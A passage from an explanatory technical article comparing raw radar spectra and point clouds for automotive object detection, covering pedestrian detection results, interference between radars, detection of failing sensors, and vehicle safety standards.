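On the official split, spectra do better than point clouds only after the network has had the right pretraining, which is the paper's main point. On the new drives, however, spectra were already 6 points ahead with ordinary training. The whole lead came from pedestrians, whom the point-cloud detector almost never found.

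Another result suggests that the cause was missing velocity information rather than the threshold, unlike in the example with the truck. When the researchers kept the dense spectra but averaged over velocity, the score for pedestrians on new drives was only 1.5 with ordinary training, so keeping weak echoes was evidently not enough without the velocities. This agrees with the Delft experiment, where removing velocity did more harm than removing weak cells. The exact pedestrian scores are uncertain because they are based on 14 test drives with 1,408 labelled pedestrians, many of whom are probably the same people in successive frames.

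Another experiment in *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* supports the other side. The researchers cleaned every spectrum with the pretrained network and trained a new detector from scratch on the cleaned spectra. Its score on the official split rose from 48.9 to 52.0. Removing information helped, as it did with the noise remover that Turgeman and Tirer used on photographs, but in both cases a network had learned from data what to remove.

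Pretraining also reduced the need for labels. The pretrained detector scored 50.4 with a quarter of the labelled data, compared with 48.9 for the detector trained on all the labelled data without pretraining. On RADIal, pretraining raised the score by only about one point, from 89.0 to 90.0.

The objection about computing demands still holds. Detection ran 11 times more slowly with the full spectra than with point clouds. An Nvidia B200, a data-centre processor, processed about 10 frames a second, and a car has far less computing power. The experiment also doesn't test the 2020 argument about new sensors, because the training and test data come from the same radar. The stricter split puts every type of weather in both the training and test data, so it doesn't test detection in unfamiliar weather either.

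### Interference from other radars

Every additional car with a radar can also cause interference. Ristea, Anghel and Ionescu (2020), in *Estimating the Magnitude and Phase of Automotive Radar Signals*, explain that a chirp from another radar can raise the noise until it hides real objects. A CFAR detector responds by raising its threshold. If interference makes the average noise ten times as strong, the threshold in the pedestrian example rises from 12.5 to about 125, and the detector misses the pedestrian even without a truck.

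In the samples, the same interference can be brief. It lasts for

2F / |k − k′|

where F is the highest frequency the receiver lets through and k and k′ are the rates at which the two chirps rise. With F at 6 MHz and rates of 35 and 15 MHz per microsecond, it lasts 0.6 microseconds, or about 2% of a 28-microsecond chirp. An engineer can set those samples to zero. After a Fourier transform over the whole chirp, the burst is spread over many distances and is much harder to separate. If the two rates are nearly equal, however, the interference can fill most of the chirp, and then zeroing would delete the echoes too.

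Ristea and colleagues trained a network to remove the interference and restore both magnitude and phase. Its average phase error was 6.58°, compared with 12.55° for zeroing. At this stage, phase gives an object's direction. If the phase difference between two antennas half a wavelength apart is wrong by 12.55°, an object straight ahead appears 4° to the side, or 3.5 m at a distance of 50 m. An error of 6.58° would roughly halve that offset. A radar with many antennas can average out some of this error.

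The network received real and imaginary parts together with the magnitude, which can be computed from them. It did significantly worse without the magnitude, and versions that had to output the phase directly never learned the task. As in the Glasgow radar recordings, the format mattered even though the information was the same. The researchers trained the network on generated signals with up to three sources of interference and tested it with up to six. This study and those of ADCNet, the Delft detector and K-Radar did not test whether a vehicle detector works better with raw or processed data under interference.

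### Detecting a failing sensor

The radar itself can also fail, and a point cloud may hide the fault. If dirt blocks half of the radar's cover, weak echoes drop below the detection threshold and the cloud has fewer points, just as it would on an empty road. Raw samples keep the noise level and the differences between receivers, which could reveal the fault.

Mallick and colleagues tested this by creating physical faults on a car-mounted radar. A motor shook the sensor, a jig turned it by 5° or 10°, a plastic sheet covered 30% or 60% of its front, and copper tape covered 6 or 10 of the 16 receiving antennas. They made one five-minute recording for each fault at each severity and one with a healthy sensor.

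Networks trained on the first part of each recording and tested on the last part identified the fault almost perfectly, with F1 scores of up to 0.99. In the harder test, the networks were trained on one severity of each fault and tested on the other. The researchers saved the version of each network that did best on the test data, which inflates the scores, so the table also gives the final version's results where available.

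| Input | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Map of distance and velocity | 0.628 | 0.591 |
| Samples with absolute phase | 0.545 | – |
| Samples with absolute phase, plus map | 0.485 | 0.441 |
| Standardised magnitude of samples | 0.631 | 0.497 |
| Change of phase between chirps | 0.399 | 0.382 |
| Standardised magnitude and change of phase | 0.612 | 0.580 |
| Standardised magnitude and change of phase, plus map | 0.663 | 0.601 |

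Raw samples with absolute phase did clearly worse than the processed map. Each recording has its own constant phase offsets, which are unrelated to the fault but identify the recording, so a network can learn them as a shortcut. Using the change in phase from one chirp to the next cancels these offsets. If the phase in one channel goes from 10° to 40° in one recording and from 110° to 140° in another, the change is 30° both times. Standardising the magnitude similarly removes differences in overall strength. Both steps are fixed formulas, so the best result with raw samples depended on a designed input.

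Whether phase helped depends on whether one compares the best or the final versions. In the best versions, magnitude alone did as well as magnitude with the change of phase. In the final versions, adding phase raised the score from 0.497 to 0.580. The best combination beat the plain map by 3.5 points in the best versions but by only one point in the final versions, where the map's score comes from a single training run.

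Raw samples had a clearer advantage when frames were cut short. With only the first 4 of 64 chirps, the network that used standardised magnitude and change of phase scored 0.479 across severities, while the network that used the map scored 0.127. But the map network had trained only on complete frames, so it might do better if it trained on short ones.

Some results are hard to explain by physics. Mallick and colleagues say that turning the radar by a few degrees barely changes a map of distance and velocity, yet the map network recognised 84% of the frames with a turned sensor. It may have used something else these recordings had in common, such as the surroundings. All recordings come from one day and one device. Only one of them shows a healthy radar, so the experiment can't show how often such a monitor would raise a false alarm on another healthy radar.

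Rad-R tests fault diagnosis but does not show how faults affect object detection. Some faults would harm both kinds of input equally. If the sensor is turned by 10° without correction, an object 50 m away appears almost 9 m to the side in both spectra and point clouds. The effect of covered antennas is less certain. A network trained on samples from a healthy radar might misread the unfamiliar differences between channels, while standard processing would blur directions and lose weak objects. A comparison would require recordings from a faulty radar in which pedestrians and vehicles are labelled.

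### Field evidence and safety standards

No public comparison of raw and processed radar inputs appears to use data from deployed vehicles. The experiments used research cars or a test track, and none of the comparisons of object detectors included a radar model, type of weather or level of interference that was missing from the training data.

Investigations and recalls are unlikely to fill this gap. NHTSA's investigation of Teslas in poor visibility concerns cameras. Even when a radar is involved, investigators see only how the whole vehicle behaved. To find out whether a threshold removed a pedestrian's echo, they would need the radar cube from that moment, but a sensor that passes on only points has already discarded it. Keeping all the samples would take a lot of storage, about 430 GB per hour for the radar in Rad-R.

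Safety standards leave the choice of input to the manufacturer. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken receiver. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a pedestrian whom a working radar can't separate from a truck. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. All three require the manufacturer to argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a detector that uses spectra, this evidence would have to include tests after a change of sensor or modulation, where Ulrich and colleagues predicted a weakness. For a detector that uses point clouds, it would have to include tests with weak echoes beside strong ones, and the testers would need a camera or lidar to count the pedestrians missing from the point cloud.
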